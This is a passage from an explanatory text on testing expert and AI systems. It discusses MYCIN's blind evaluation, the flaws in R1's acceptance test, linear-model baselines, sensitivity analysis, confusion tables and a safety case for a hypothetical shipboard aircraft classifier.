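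*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third evaluation, which addressed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied cases of meningitis. Seven Stanford physicians, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case into one format, and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing that a program had written any of them. The table shows some of the results.

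| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, which would look poor without the human prescribers' scores for comparison. The best prescriber scored 62.5%. That difference is only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the fair conclusion is that MYCIN performed about as well as the Stanford specialists.

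The evaluators were an inconsistent standard. *The Problem of Evaluation* later reported that any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. They accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about 50% of the time. When the analysis scored the evaluators' own recommendations the same way, half of the evaluators did better than every prescriber, including MYCIN. The finding that no human scored above 62.5% therefore applies to the people who prescribed in the test, not to specialists in general.

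The last column of the table works much like a partial safety rule, since it counts only one dangerous error. The physicians who treated the patients never made that error, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A doctor who gave every patient every antibiotic would also never make the error, just as a system that labelled every aircraft hostile would never miss a hostile one. The evaluators' ratings guard against this. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten cases without the error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

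The ship's engineer can copy most of this design. Officers of different ranks and the classifier label the same recorded tracks, all the labels go onto identical forms, and a panel from other ships rates them. Including some tracks twice would show how much of the disagreement with the classifier comes from inconsistency in the panel's ratings. MYCIN's evaluators rated identical treatments of the same patient differently 22 times and rejected a treatment identical to their own 15 times. The forms should also be short, because some evaluators in MYCIN's second study took more than a year to return theirs.

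### What went wrong with R1's fifty orders

R1 was a rule-based program that worked out how the 90 or so components of a VAX computer fitted together. According to its developer, in its acceptance test at Digital Equipment Corporation in late 1979, six experts checked its output for the 50 most recent orders, ten orders at a time (McDermott, in *The Formative Years*; Rushby's second-hand account has twelve experts). They found 12 mistakes. The developers corrected the program after each group of ten, and Digital put R1 into regular use.

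Rushby reports that a year later a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. McDermott's figures are slightly better. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and the causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups. Three were faults in R1 (wrong component descriptions, wrong rules and missing rules), and the other two were input errors and misunderstandings by the person reporting. By that breakdown, R1 was at fault in roughly 24% of orders.

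If no order contained more than one mistake, R1 got 12 of the 50 orders wrong, which is also 24%. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the test measured R1's error rate fairly well and that Digital misread the result. After the test, people at Digital expected R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, presumably because McDermott had fixed every mistake they had seen. Rushby criticizes Digital for confusing testing for development with testing for acceptance. Because the program changed after each group of ten, nobody had tested the final version on new orders.

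The choice of cases made this worse. Many of the latest 50 orders were trivial, and nobody looked for difficult ones on which R1 might fail. Yet R1 had grown from about 250 rules to about 750 in the months before the test, largely to handle special situations. McDermott later conceded that R1 had processed "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

Digital also had no agreed standard, and the experts disagreed about the right way to configure a machine. It had not involved the factories enough either. About 20% of orders lacked some necessary component, and R1 added the missing components, as its developers had intended. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the output less useful, because the factory assembled whatever it could from such an order and asked the customer about the rest. R1's developers had to add a second mode of working, a need they would not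 have found by testing for correctness.

The engineer can avoid R1's problem with test cases by choosing them for coverage, meaning how well they represent the inputs the classifier will receive. Rushby passes on advice to combine random cases, obscure ones that experts find hard, and cases that experts invent for situations with no records. He adds that every rule in a rule-based program should fire in at least one test and fail to fire in another. For the ship, the engineer might collect at least 50 tracks for each of the 12 inputs where the classifier has a choice, even if some of those inputs rarely occur at sea. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that invented cases tend to suit a system's known strengths, so someone other than its builder should write them.

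### A simple model as a floor and a filter

Good coverage may require thousands of tracks, and a panel of officers has time to judge only a fraction of them. Rushby found a partial remedy in the work of psychologists who had compared expert judgement with linear models, which multiply each piece of evidence by a weight and add the results. He cites an experiment by Dawes and Corrigan on predicting students' grades. The table gives each method's average validity, which is the correlation between its predictions and the grades (1 is perfect and 0 is useless).

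| Method | Validity |
|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.37 |
| Linear models fitted to the judges' predictions | 0.43 |
| Linear models with random weights | 0.51 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear model fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

A model of the judges outperformed the judges, probably because it applied the same weights every time and they didn't. The last figure may overstate how well its method performs, since a model fitted to one set of grades usually does somewhat worse on new ones. This concern doesn't apply to the equal-weight model, which needed no fitting.

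According to Dawes and Corrigan, linear models do well when the evidence is noisy, the outcome is noisy, and a higher value of each piece of evidence always favors the same outcome, whatever the others show. Raw speed breaks the last condition on the ship, because an aircraft can be suspiciously slow as well as suspiciously fast. The size of the difference between its speed and an airliner's would satisfy it.

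The ship's model could give an aircraft one point each for having no IFF reply, being outside a corridor, flying at an unusual speed and approaching the ship. Three or four points would mean "hostile". This model serves first as a baseline. If a network with hundreds of units can't clearly beat it on aircraft without a lock, the navy has little reason to accept the network's complexity.

The simple model can also filter test cases. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 recorded tracks and the panel can judge 1,000. The classifier and the simple model agree on 9,200 tracks and disagree on 800. The panel judges all 800 disagreements and a random sample of 200 agreements. It sides with the classifier on 500 of the disagreements and 198 of the sampled agreements.

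The classifier's raw score is 698 out of 1,000, or about 70%, but most of those tracks were there because they were difficult. To estimate its score on all 10,000, the engineer scales the agreements back up:

(500 + 0.99 × 9,200) / 10,000 ≈ 96%

The same sample implies that the classifier and the model are both wrong on about 92 of the 9,200 tracks where they agree. These errors may be the worst, because an attacker who imitates an airliner would fool both programs. The engineer should therefore send the panel every recording of a real or simulated attack, even when the programs agree.

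### Small changes that flip the label

The engineer can learn more from each expensive case by changing it slightly and running it again, which is called sensitivity analysis. Rushby recommends it because much of the distrust of AI software comes from the fear that very similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs. On the ship, the engineer might vary each track's speed, height and heading by the radar's known error, vary the confidence of each report by a few per cent, and record every change of label.

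Some flips are unavoidable, because any classifier that turns a continuous speed into one of four labels has to switch labels at some speed. A flip from "neutral" to "unknown" is usually harmless, since an officer might also be unsure at that speed. But a flip from "neutral" to "hostile" deserves the panel's attention if the aircraft sped up by only two knots, because an officer wouldn't notice the difference.

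Other flips are correct, and the engineer should check that they happen. When a lock appears on an aircraft with no IFF reply, the restricted lock rule requires the label to become "hostile" even if nothing else about the track has changed. A classifier that stayed at "neutral" would look stable but break the rule. Rushby acknowledges that sensitivity analysis favours continuity, which is dangerous where superficially similar symptoms call for very different diagnoses. Even then, he would expect some additional evidence to support the change. On the ship, the lock is that evidence, and it is sufficient by itself under the rule.

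A flip counts against the classifier only if no safety rule requires it and the panel wouldn't also change its label. The test can't detect a label that is wrong but stable, such as "neutral" for every slow bomber, so the engineer still needs the panel's verdicts.

### When accuracy rises and more attackers get through

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures such as "90% correct" meaningless because they depend on which cases the tester chose. Their example is a program that predicts bankruptcy. About 95% to 98% of firms survive a given year, so the program could classify 90% to 95% of firms correctly while finding only a quarter to a half of those that fail.

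A confusion table avoids this by counting each kind of error separately. In the invented example below, a panel has labelled 1,000 tracks, and the engineer compares an old version of the classifier with a retrained one. Each cell gives the old count, then the new one. "Unknown" can be a correct answer, because the panel may decide that the evidence is inconclusive.

| Panel's label | Classifier: friend | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: hostile | Classifier: unknown | Total |
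|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 180 → 184 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 10 | 200 |
| Neutral | 5 → 4 | 510 → 570 | 15 → 4 | 70 → 22 | 600 |
| Hostile | 0 → 0 | 3 → 14 | 42 → 28 | 5 → 8 | 50 |
| Unknown | 5 → 5 | 30 → 42 | 10 → 3 | 105 → 100 | 150 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal. The old version got 180 + 510 + 42 + 105 = 837 tracks right and the new one 184 + 570 + 28 + 100 = 882, so accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.2%. False "hostile" labels also fell, from 25 to 7. But the number of hostile aircraft missed rose from 8 to 22 out of 50, including 14 that the new version labelled neutral. Retraining made the classifier more likely to label a track "neutral", which raised overall accuracy because there were 600 neutral tracks and only 50 hostile ones.

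Checking the safety rules doesn't reveal the change. Suppose 20 of the 50 hostile aircraft had a lock and gave no reply, and both versions labelled all 20 correctly, as the restricted lock rule requires. All the misses are then among the other 30, where the rules allow any label. The old version missed 8 of those 30 (27%) and the new one missed 22 (73%). If the engineer reported only the results for all 50, the 20 guaranteed successes would make both versions look better at judging aircraft than they are.

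The engineer should therefore publish separate tables for inputs where the rules fix the label, inputs where they only exclude one, and inputs where they leave it open. The rates along each table's rows are the most useful figures, because they don't depend on how many aircraft of each kind the tester included. The navy can also set a limit for each cell before testing. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that mistaking an A for a B may be tolerable even when mistaking it for a C never is. On the ship, the limit might be loose for labelling a hostile aircraft "unknown" and close to zero for labelling it "friend".

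### One argument from rules, measurements and assumptions

The navy now has several kinds of evidence about the classifier, and none can replace another. Breaking the lock rule is unacceptable however accurate the classifier is, and proving that it follows the rule doesn't show whether it correctly classifies the 30 aircraft that never locked on. Safety engineers usually combine such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that divides one broad claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The ship's safety case might look like this.

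| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rules require sensible labels | Past incidents | Future attackers use their radars in similar ways |
| Every label on the screen obeys the rules | A proof, an output checker or both | The lock and IFF reports are correct |
| Where the rules leave a choice, the classifier misses no more than a stated share of attackers | A blind comparison on new cases | The test tracks resemble those the ship will meet, and the panel is a fair standard |
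| The crew decide better with the labels than without them | Trials with and without the classifier | Crews behave in trials as they would at sea |

The last claim needs its own test because the classifier only advises the crew. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest giving the same cases to two groups of users, one with the system and one without it. They also describe a test of an auditing program called EDP-XPERT, in which a significant number of junior specialists changed their answers after seeing the program's. Officers may do the same, so the trials should include tracks that the classifier gets wrong.

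The claims can be joined with some arithmetic. In the test, 40% of hostile aircraft had a lock and gave no reply. In the earlier example, the receiver detected a lock and attached it to the right aircraft about 94% of the time. Suppose, cautiously, that the classifier misses the attacker in the other 6%. The overall share of attackers missed is then:

- Old version: 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.27 ≈ 18%
- New version: 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 46%

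Both versions obey the restricted lock rule. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from aircraft that the rule doesn't cover, so further work on the proof would achieve little. More testing would help, because with 8 misses in 30, the true miss rate could be as high as about 43% at 95% confidence. At that rate, even the old version would miss about 28% of attackers overall.

The result also depends on how attackers behave. If they learned to wait until the last moment to lock on, so that only 10% locked on early enough to matter, the old version would miss about 25% of attackers and the new one about 67%. The classifier would be unchanged, and every proof about it would still be valid.

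Each assumption in the safety case needs a named person to monitor it and a specified event that triggers a review of the argument. A jump in the checker's intervention rate would trigger a review of the claim that depends on correct lock and IFF reports. If an unfamiliar radar appeared in the region, the claims about the incidents and the test tracks would need review. Retraining the classifier, even to fix a single mistake, would trigger a review of the claims that rest on the proof and the measurements.
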